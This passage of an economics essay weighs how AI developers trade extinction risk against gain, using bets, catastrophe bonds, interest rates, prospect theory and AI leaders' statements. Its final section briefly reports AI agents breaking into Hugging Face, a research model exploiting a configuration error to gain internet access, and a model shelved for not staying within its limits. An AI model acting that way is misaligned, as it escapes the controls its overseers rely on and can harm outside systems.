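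The bet resembles a loan that the borrower need not repay if everyone dies. Its odds therefore depend on the *real interest rate*, the interest rate after inflation is subtracted. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow for 13 years at a real rate $r$, the bet is worth taking for him when his probability of extinction exceeds

$$1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}$$

This comes to 35% at a real rate of 2% and about zero at 5.5%, since at the higher rate $100 would double in 13 years anyway. Caplan describes the bet as mainly a wager that real rates stay below 5.5%.

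Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet. He paid Greg Colburn $250 and will receive $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. His money would now double in under four years, so at a real interest rate of 2%, Colburn must put the chance of extinction above about 46% for the bet to be worthwhile.

Bets like these would be hard to turn into a market. When the first one appeared on Econlib (2017), a reader named Ted Sanders thought its value depended most on whether both parties would remember to settle in 2030. The pessimist benefits only if he spends the money before the world ends, but spending it makes him less likely to be able to repay. If the optimist demands security, the pessimist has to lock up money he wanted to spend. The bet would also do little to influence a rich developer. An extra billion dollars to spend before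 the end adds almost nothing to the utility of someone who already has twenty billion, and his victims receive nothing.

Caplan says he has never met anyone who feared AI extinction and claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his last years. He takes this as a sign that people who say they fear it don't believe it. The inference is fair for someone who claims to be nearly certain of an early death, but weak for someone who puts the risk at 1% a year. For that person, a loan at a real rate of 3% effectively costs about 2%, and he will most likely live to repay it. Someone who fears extinction may also prefer to keep his money for preventing it.

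### Disasters that leave someone to pay

Markets can put a price on catastrophes that leave buyers and sellers alive. Insurers already pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through *catastrophe bonds*, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI company would pay them a yearly premium. If an AI system caused a disaster that met the bond's conditions, the investors' money would help pay for the damage.

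The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. Because nobody can estimate that figure well, they would want a further four to six times as much for bearing the risk, so the company would pay

$$2\%+(4\text{ to }6)\times2\%=10\text{–}14\%$$

of the sum covered each year. Five companies that each paid $10 million a year could together buy $350–500 million of cover. That might pay for another Love Canal, but it is only about two millionths of the $200 trillion in damages from the pandemic imagined earlier. The proposal expects the market to grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would still leave almost all of a very large disaster uncovered.

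The bond's conditions are also hard to write. A court ruling would identify the company responsible, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not coincide with harm. A threshold for losses across the industry would avoid arguments over blame, but competitors would share the cost of one company's failure.

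The bonds in the AI Frontiers proposal are meant to make even extinction less likely, since companies with better safety ratings would pay lower premiums. This could work if the precautions that prevent the disasters the bonds cover also prevent extinction. The incentive would be small at first, though. A bad rating that doubled a company's premium would cost it another $10 million a year, which is very little for a company worth over a trillion dollars. The proposal also suggests that if investors refused to buy the bonds, that would show the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors could just as easily refuse because they didn't trust the bonds' conditions, or didn't want an asset that would lose its value just as their AI shares collapsed.

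### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Extinction risk cancels out when people choose between two assets, but it affects the choice between saving and spending. Someone who expects to die soon has less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer him a higher interest rate.

Take a person who consumes $c_0$ this year and $c_1$ next year. He discounts next year's utility at the rate $\rho$, and everyone dies in the meantime with probability $\delta$. If he saves one more dollar, he gives up its value to him now, $u'(c_0)$. Next year he gets back $1+r$ dollars, each worth $u'(c_1)$, provided that he is alive. He is content with what he saves when the two sides balance:

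$$u'(c_0)=\frac{1-\delta}{1+\rho}\,(1+r)\,u'(c_1)$$

With the usual utility function, an extra dollar is worth $c^{-\gamma}$. If consumption grows at the rate $g$, then

$$1+r=\frac{(1+\rho)(1+g)^{\gamma}}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad r\approx\rho+\gamma g+\delta$$

Faster growth raises the interest rate because people who expect to be richer want to spend some of that wealth now. Extinction risk raises it because people may never spend their savings. Uncertainty about future income lowers it because people save more as a precaution, but the equation leaves this out.

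If $\rho$ is 1%, growth is 1.5% a year and $\gamma$ is 1, the real interest rate is 2.5%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% raises it to 3.5%. Without that risk, growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%.

Long-term bonds matter most because their yields (the yearly return to someone who buys now and holds the bond until it matures) cover the decades in which AI might transform the economy. But investors' uncertainty about what will happen weakens the signal considerably. The table shows how many percentage points different beliefs would add to the real yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity. In the boom scenario, growth jumps from 1.5% to 10% after ten years.

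| Probability investors give the event | Extinction within 30 years | Boom, γ = 1 | Boom, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

A high yield could mean that investors expect either an economic boom or extinction. A one-in-ten chance of either adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yield, which could easily be lost among the effects of ordinary economic news. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If investors agreed with him, a ten-year bond would have to yield about one percentage point more, which would be easier to detect.

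### Low rates as evidence against an early transformation

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in January 2023 to question predictions that transformative AI would arrive soon. Investors who believed those predictions should have demanded high real rates whether they expected AI to enrich them or kill them, yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Either transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or financial markets were badly wrong. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the theory further.

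Their argument holds only if real rates follow expected growth in practice. Earlier researchers had found a weak or negative relationship, but many had used short-term rates, which depend heavily on central banks. Chow and colleagues compared medium-term real rates across countries and found that the rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where faster growth then occurred. Nobody can test the extinction term that way, because no country has data on it.

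The argument is strongest against confident predictions. Low yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in a 90% chance of boom or extinction within 30 years. They are consistent with a widespread belief in a 10% chance of extinction, which is still several times the risk the public in the earlier examples would accept.

Growth may also affect saving in more complicated ways than the equation assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take several forms. If growth mostly brings new products, people may want to save for things they can't buy yet. Someone who expected AI to extend his life by several centuries would also have a good reason to save.

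The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds later rose from about 1.5% in January 2023 to around 2.5% during much of 2025. By the equation, that extra percentage point could mean that investors had come to expect a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years or, if γ is 1, growth one percentage point faster over the same period. But the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates to fight inflation, and the US government was borrowing heavily, so it had to attract more savers.

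Borrowing for data centres may also push rates up, because the companies that build them compete with governments and home buyers for the same savings. This could happen even if lenders expect only an ordinary return from AI. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, still treats the fact that interest rates do not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations as something to explain.

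### Bond yields around AI releases

Many other things affect the level of yields, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields change when news about AI arrives. They used the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took the possibility of a boom or extinction more seriously after a release, yields should have risen, according to the simple equation.

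Yields fell instead, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found about a 4% probability that a change this large would occur by chance in the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. For a period twice as long, the probability was 13%, which is not statistically significant.

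They also sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that seemed to bring good news about AI progress, and this result was significant over both periods.

The sample is small, and the release periods often overlap. One date, in March 2023, came days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. At some horizons, the falls in yields around good-news releases stayed statistically significant when any one date was removed, but removing certain pairs or trios made them insignificant. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. A sample with more open models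 might therefore have shown a smaller effect.

Taken literally, the equation implies that investors responded to each release by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or an abundance so great that money loses its value). With γ = 2, the average release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the equation multiplies growth by γ.

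These effects look too large when added up. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Alternatively, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points, which is possible only if it started at 2.9% or higher. Changing fears of extinction can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected bonds that paid on the same date, and the chance of extinction cancels out of that comparison.

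Economists have since proposed several reasons why good news about AI might lower rates. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone shares in growth. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that rates can fall because AI enriches people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds may expect their wages to fall and so want to save more. In another account, the gains go to rich people who save most of them, partly in bonds.

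Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), had the opposite result, with a race to own AI raising interest rates before the technology arrives. Because two reasonable models by the same economist give effects in opposite directions, it is very hard to infer investors' beliefs from yields alone.

AI could also lower yields by improving public finances. If it made the economy grow faster, the US government would collect more tax and might find its debt easier to repay, so lenders would accept a lower yield. The investment firm PIMCO lists both improved public finances and precautionary saving as reasons why AI could lower rates. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against the public finances explanation.

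### Traders who can't profit from being right

Low yields would be stronger evidence about extinction risk if traders who feared extinction could make money by correcting them. A trader could borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back after the price fell. If real yields rose from 2.5% to 4.5%, a 30-year bond with a single final payment would lose about 45% of its value.

He makes this profit only if other investors come to share his fear while there is still time to spend it. If they stay calm until everyone dies, he will have paid to hold his position and gained nothing, even though he was right about the risk. A fund manager whose clients judge him every quarter would struggle to keep such a position, however good his evidence. A trader who foresees a boom is much more likely to profit, so yields are probably slower to reflect the fear of extinction than the hope of growth.

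Ordinary savers may not correct prices either. Many save through pension schemes that take a fixed share of their wages, or have too little money to change their plans. Others have never thought about extinction from AI or find the idea absurd. Low yields could mean that investors have considered the risk and dismissed it, or that few have considered it.

Share prices might help show whether investors expect a boom or extinction, since only a boom should raise profits. Andrews and Farboodi found little clear movement around the releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the laboratories.

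### What people did when they feared nuclear war

The Cold War offers some evidence on whether fear of a catastrophe changes how much people save. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) argued that people are less willing to save when the threat grows because they expect a shorter future. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard model of American saving since the Second World War.

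Surveys of individuals support the idea. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. They found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Some other difference between fearful and confident people could still explain the result, but it matches the broader pattern that Russett and Slemrod describe, in which saving falls as fear of war rises, over time and across countries.

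Prices responded less clearly in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The day after President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba, American shares fell by 2.63%, compared with nearly 7% on a single day that May. In *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) found that uncertainty had a significant effect on the worst 1% of daily returns, but they doubt that markets can properly price something as final as nuclear annihilation.

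Investors did pay attention to who would suffer most. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, compared 601 companies by the location of their headquarters. On the day after the address, shares of companies based in the ten most populous urban areas, which experts and the public thought were more likely targets, fell by 0.73 percentage points more than those of the other companies. The gap shrank as the crisis eased.

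Such a comparison makes sense only if some investors expect to survive. Most Americans gave themselves no better than even odds of living through a nuclear war, but a majority also believed that the country could recover. A factory far from the bombs might still have an owner afterward. Extinction would leave no owners anywhere, so no company would be a safer investment than another.

Finer also asked whether the fall in share prices was large enough. Using surveys and the record of earlier crises, he estimated that people would have put the chance of such a crisis ending in nuclear war at 9%. To reconcile that belief with the market's reaction, he needed a risk aversion (γ) of 2.0 if war halved survivors' consumption, and 1.4 if it cut consumption by 90%. Economists who study disaster risk usually assume 3 or more. Investors may therefore have underreacted, been less risk-averse than economists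 suppose, or held different beliefs from the people who answered the surveys.

Yields on US government debt barely moved, which looks like calm but need not have been. Suppose investors did see a 9% chance of war within the month, and expected it to kill half of them and halve the consumption of the rest. With logarithmic utility, each surviving investor would value a dollar twice as much as before, and each dead one not at all. A short-term government bill that still paid out would then be worth

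$$0.91\times1+0.045\times2+0.045\times0=1$$

times its former value, so its yield would not change. With γ = 2, a dollar would be worth four times as much to the survivors and the yield would fall. The same 9% chance of killing everyone would leave the bill worth only 0.91 of its former value, and lenders would want about 10% more back at the end of the month.

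## How earlier winnings change the willingness to gamble

The calculations so far assume that a person's choices depend on how much money he has, not on how he got it. In expected-utility theory, two founders with $20 billion and the same risk aversion (γ) accept the same bets, even if one has just made his money and the other has just fallen from $40 billion. Psychologists have found that recent gains and losses affect people's choices, so a founder who has won heavily might gamble more than his γ implies.

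He might also stake more dollars because he is richer. If γ is constant, a person stakes the same share of his wealth on a favourable bet however rich he is, so someone who becomes a thousand times richer stakes a thousand times as much. To find an effect of winning itself, researchers look for changes in behaviour too large for the change in wealth to explain.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

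In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave two groups the same choice, worded differently. The first group imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds, then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing; 84% took the sure 500. The second group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing; 69% gambled. In both cases, the safe option left a person with 1,500 and the gamble left them with 1,000 or 2,000.

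Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, which is often what they have now. In 1992 they estimated the value of a gain or loss $x$ as

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88}&\text{if }x\ge0\\-2.25\,(-x)^{0.88}&\text{if }x<0\end{cases}$$

The 2.25 measures *loss aversion*, meaning that losing $100 hurts more than twice as much as winning $100 pleases. Because the exponent is below 1, a second $100 won or lost matters less than the first. This makes people cautious when they choose between gains but willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss. People also give too much weight to small probabilities. By the 1992 estimates, they treat a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%, and a 10% chance of a gain as about 19%.

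People may become less willing to gamble over losses as the stakes grow. In *Averting risk in the face of large losses*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre gave participants an 80% chance of losing up to €90. Many participants gambled over small amounts, but when the amounts were large they tended to avoid fair gambles, contrary to prospect theory.

### Betting with winnings

Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson (1990) offered business students real-money bets after a win or a loss.

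| What had just happened | The gamble | The alternative | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No bet | 70% |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No bet | 40% |
| Lost $30 | One-in-three chance of winning $30 | $10 for certain | 60% |

Thaler and Johnson called the result in the first row the *house-money effect*, because gamblers call money won from a casino "house money". Students who had lost were more cautious, unless a gamble gave them a chance to break even.

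One explanation is that earlier winnings cushion later losses. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, write this as a formula. If a person has won $Z$ so far and the next bet brings him $X$, its value to him is

$$v=\begin{cases}X&\text{if }X\ge -Z\\ \lambda(X+Z)-Z&\text{if }X<-Z\end{cases}$$

where λ is his loss aversion. Losses hurt more than gains please only once they exceed his winnings. If λ is 2.25, the $9 bet is worth −5.6 to someone who has won nothing, because the possible loss counts more than double. To someone who has just won $30 it is worth zero, so even a slight taste for gambling would make him accept. The formula also implies that he should avoid stakes larger than his winnings. In experiments by Merkle and his co-authors, participants with winnings almost never staked more than they had won.

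The house-money effect seems less dependable than Thaler and Johnson's percentages suggest. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates money won by gambling from money that people simply receive, such as a fee for taking part in an experiment. Windfalls consistently made people more tolerant of risk, but gambling gains had this effect much less consistently. A founder's fortune comes from a risky venture, so the result for gambling gains is the relevant one.

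The broader idea behind the effect is *mental accounting*, in which people sort money into separate accounts by its source or purpose. This idea has held up fairly well. *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers, 2025) summarises a large replication by Li and Feldman of 17 problems that Thaler had reviewed. The results supported 11 of the original findings, gave mixed support to three and did not support the other three.

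### Losses on paper and losses paid

Some studies find that people take more risk after a loss, and others find that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that the difference depends on whether the loss is final. A *paper loss* could still reverse, such as a fall in the price of an unsold share. A loss is *realised* when the money changes hands. Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one.

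Merkle and colleagues repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people. Each person could stake up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die. One number out of six paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. After the third roll, the experimenters settled up with half of the groups and left the other groups' gains and losses on paper. Among people who were losing, those with paper losses staked 16 cents more on the last roll than those who had settled. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents in Imas's experiment.

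The effect was clearer among people who were winning. Those with paper gains staked 22 cents more than those who had already received their money, a significant difference. Participants seem to have treated winnings as their own once they received them. Anthropic's founders hold most of their wealth in unsold shares, so on this account they should be bolder with those shares than with the same sum in the bank.

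However, the result may depend on the kind of bet. The die game is *positively skewed*, meaning it usually brings a small loss but occasionally a large gain. Merkle and colleagues also tested 304 people on symmetric bets and on *negatively skewed* ones, which usually bring a small gain but occasionally a large loss. They found no significant difference between paper and realised results for either kind. Nielsen (*Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, 2019) also found little difference with negatively skewed bets, though people still took more risk after gains and less after losses.

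A leading AI developer who expects to succeed but sees a small chance of killing everyone faces a negatively skewed bet. The experiments give little reason to think that a developer facing such a bet would treat paper results differently from realized ones. They apply better to a struggling competitor whose last attempt to catch up will probably fail.

Real gamblers also behave roughly as Imas predicted. Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking*, studied individual records from casino slot machines and counted losses as realised when a customer left the casino. Customers took more risk as their losses grew during a visit. They took less risk on later visits if they had left with large losses, but small losses made no difference.

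### Game shows and trading floors

Laboratory stakes are tiny compared with a founder's fortune. To study larger stakes, Thierry Post, Martijn van den Assem, Guido Baltussen and Thaler (2008) examined the choices of 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American versions of the television show *Deal or No Deal*. Each contestant owns one of 26 sealed briefcases, which contain different prizes of up to €5 million in the Dutch version. He opens the others in stages to learn which prizes are left, and after each stage a "banker" offers to buy his briefcase.

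Contestants became less risk-averse after very bad or very good luck. Frank, a Dutch contestant, turned down €75,000, then opened the briefcase containing the last large prize. When only €10 and €10,000 remained, he refused €6,000, which was more than the average of the two, and went home with €10. Susanne, a German contestant, had been lucky throughout and had only €100,000 and €150,000 left. She refused a sure €125,000 and won the larger prize.

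The tendency to care less about risk when the amounts are small probably doesn't fully explain Frank's choice. €6,000 is a lot of money, and when Post and colleagues ran the game with students, those who could win up to €5,000 made much the same choices as those who could win up to €500. This suggests that contestants compared each amount with what they had earlier expected to win. Game show applicants may enjoy gambling more than most people, but that doesn't explain why the same person's choices would change during the game.

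Professional traders also respond to earlier results, but the direction differs between studies. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway (2005) studied 426 traders who dealt in government bond futures with their own money at the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders were about 16% more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon after a losing morning than after a winning one. Yu-Jane Liu and colleagues (2010) found the opposite among market makers on the Taiwan Futures Exchange, who took more risk after winning mornings. The distinction between paper and realised losses does not obviously explain the difference, because both groups were partway through a trading day.

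*How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* follows individual bettors on horse races and finds evidence for the house-money effect, which agrees better with the Taiwanese result. Earlier outcomes affect risk taking in all of these settings, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that winners take more risks.

### Targets and survival

In James March and Zur Shapira's (1992) model, how much risk a manager takes depends on what he is thinking about. He may focus on an *aspiration level*, such as last year's profit or a competitor's results. If he is below it, he takes more risk the further below he is. Or he may focus on the point at which the organisation runs out of resources and fails to survive. Then he takes more risk the further he is above that point, because he can lose more before reaching it.

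When a company is struggling, a manager who thinks about his target will gamble to reach it, while one who thinks about bankruptcy will avoid anything that might ruin the company. A rich founder who trails a still richer rival has reason to take more risk on both counts, since he is far below his target and far from bankruptcy. But if "survival" means staying alive, his money does not make him any safer.

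Studies of chief executives suggest that success can encourage bold decisions. Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick (1997) found that, in 106 large acquisitions, buyers paid higher premiums when their companies had recently done well and the press had praised their chief executives. Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian (2008) found that chief executives were more likely to buy another company if their previous acquisitions had done well, although investors reacted worse to the later deals than to the first ones.

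These executives may have been overconfident rather than more willing to gamble. Billett and Qian found that they bought more of their own company's shares before the later deals, which they probably would not have done if they had thought the deals were unlikely to succeed. Overconfidence could be more dangerous in an AI developer than the house-money effect, because an overconfident developer would underestimate the chance of disaster. Philip Bromiley (1991) found that companies also took more risk after poor results.

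### Two predictions for a billionaire founder

A founder who started with nothing and now has shares worth $20 billion might regard them all as winnings he can afford to lose. Or he might compare himself with a richer rival and feel that he is losing. The table shows the lowest chance of success he would accept for a commercial gamble that would either double his fortune or wipe it out. The calculation uses Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 curve without their adjustment for probabilities.

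| His reference point | Lowest chance of success he accepts |
|---|---|
| The $20 billion he has now | 69% |
| The nothing he started with | 54% |
| A rival's $40 billion | 46% |
| A rival's $700 billion | 50% |

A founder who is used to having $20 billion wants very good odds before he risks it all to double it. He accepts much worse odds if he thinks of the money as winnings, because losing it would only return him to where he began. If a rival has $40 billion, the founder accepts a bet that loses money on average, because winning would bring him level. A rival with $700 billion affects him less, because doubling his own fortune would barely narrow the gap.

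Treating the money as winnings and envying a rival both make a founder bolder, for opposite reasons. This makes the theory hard to refute, because someone who chooses the reference point after seeing the decision can explain either boldness or caution. Gambling after a success can be explained as playing with house money, and gambling after a setback as trying to break even. If the founder plays safe after a success, the explanation can be that he has got used to his new fortune, and if he does so after a setback, that the loss felt final.

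A fair test would specify the reference point in advance. For example, before Anthropic went public, researchers could have predicted that its founders would treat the offering price of $83 as their reference point and take more risk whenever the shares fell below it. If the founders instead saw their whole holding as winnings, crossing $83 should not change how much risk they take. One company would still provide very little data, and its decisions depend on much more than the founders' feelings about the share price.

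### When the stake is one's own life

None of these studies put a participant's life at risk, and no study appears to have tested whether earlier winnings change the risk of death that people accept for further gains. The closest evidence comes from Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982), who asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery, which carries some risk of immediate death, and radiation. Of those who saw the odds as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw the same odds as chances of dying. The wording evidently affects how people think about their own deaths, but McNeil and colleagues did not test the effect of earlier wins or losses.

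The house-money effect should be weak here even if it exists, because a founder's life is not part of what he won. Suppose his fortune has made his life 1% more valuable, which is a high estimate if his utility is bounded. If his life is worth 100 in total, the felt loss from dying is 223.75 under the cushion formula, compared with 225 if he had won nothing, and that difference would hardly change his decision.

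A rival could affect a developer's willingness to gamble more than earlier winnings do. Under expected-utility theory, a developer accepts up to a 10% risk of extinction if dying would be nine times as bad for him as success would be good. Under prospect theory, his threshold depends on his reference point and on whether he gives small probabilities extra weight.

| His reference point | Probabilities taken at face value | Small probabilities given extra weight |
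|---|---|---|
| His present life | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Victory | 13% | 6.6% |

If he regards anything short of victory as a loss, he accepts two to four times as much risk as he would if he were content with his present life. But if he also overweights small probabilities, as people usually do, he accepts less risk than expected-utility theory predicts, even when he is desperate to win. These figures are only illustrative, because Kahneman and Tversky estimated their curves from choices about modest sums. His reference point seems to matter, though much less than γ did for the rich founder.

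## Whether AI leaders' words and conduct fit the argument

The public statements of an AI company's head and the decisions his company makes are more direct evidence of how he weighs his own death against victory than experiments with modest sums, which can't show this. If the leading developers are making a capped-loss calculation, those who admit a sizeable risk of catastrophe can be expected to carry on anyway, slow down only when continuing becomes worse for them personally, and resist rules that would shift losses onto them.

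### What they have said about the risk

Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Around the same time he quipped that AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". If Anyone Builds It quotes both remarks, as well as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who in 2011 put the chance of human extinction within a year of AI reaching roughly human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

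In 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In an earlier interview he had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and added that this left a 75–90% chance of everything going fine.

Elon Musk has come closest to saying that he accepts the risk. In June 2025 he said he had put off working on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. He thought the result would probably be good for humanity, but if not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that the risk of catastrophe was 10–20%, the same range he had given in March 2025, and that he saw no way to stop AI's momentum. IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* reports that he considered "incredible abundance for all" more likely.

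At a technology conference that September, someone asked Musk whether everyone would be dead in ten years. He joked that everyone will die someday anyway, according to Habertürk's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt*. He warned that the danger would grow without more precautions and proposed that the leading companies test each other's models before release.

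These men have all continued to build AI. Their estimates aren't directly comparable because they cover different events, from extinction to any very large disaster.

### The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he left in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

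In IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon gave a different explanation for each company's conduct, and neither involves a calculation about capped losses. He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

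Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. He added that current models do not threaten extinction and that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI, which means making it behave as its developers intend. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also supported Coxon, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives*.

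Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before its share offering. Coxon had little to gain from a higher share price. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew.

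Coxon's account is good evidence of what researchers tell each other but weaker evidence of why the founders continue, since he had worked for them only briefly. His departure also suggests another way a company could become reckless. If the employees most troubled by the risk resign and the others stay and get promoted, its leaders will increasingly be people who can tolerate the gamble, even if none of them ever worked out that it was in their own interest.

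### How the companies slowed down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the capped-loss argument, but a conscientious developer might want the same exception if stopping would not make anyone safer, as in Tan's race model.

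OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic also had incidents, and it disclosed in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Late in September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of another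 model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's pauses match the second prediction, because the incidents brought investigations and bad publicity that gave the company more to lose by continuing. But the incidents also showed that the models were more dangerous than people had assumed, so a company that cared only about the public would have paused at the same times. Shelving a finished model probably cost more than an 11-day halt, though customers could have sued if the company had sold a model that didn't stay within its limits.

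Anthropic's latest delay fits the argument less well. On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model, planned for November, would not begin until January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

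Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The sacrifice looks smaller given how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, estimated that they were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a year that included six weeks without progress would still bring 77% more progress than a full year at the old pace. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian press report, notes.

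The delay doesn't seem to have cost the founders much either. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share offering less than two weeks before the announcement. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which added about $3.5 billion to the value of each founder's remaining holding. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, other news may have caused the rise, since a broker began recommending the shares that day and they also joined an MSCI index. The article also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new generation of models costs far more than the last and investors want to see a path to profit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, doesn't think the industry should slow down.

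The announcement also came just before Democrats, who have promised AI legislation, were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A company that expects new rules has reason to show restraint early and help write them.

A better test should come in January 2027. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough. If he does that while rivals release stronger models and Anthropic's shares fall, the claim that leaders slow down only when it suits them will be much harder to defend. A prompt restart would be ambiguous, because the safety work might have succeeded.

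### Rules that would make the companies pay

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk both endorsed the idea. In November, he proposed laws that would let officials block the training or release of dangerous models and would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. He also wrote that complying with such laws should not protect a company from lawsuits.

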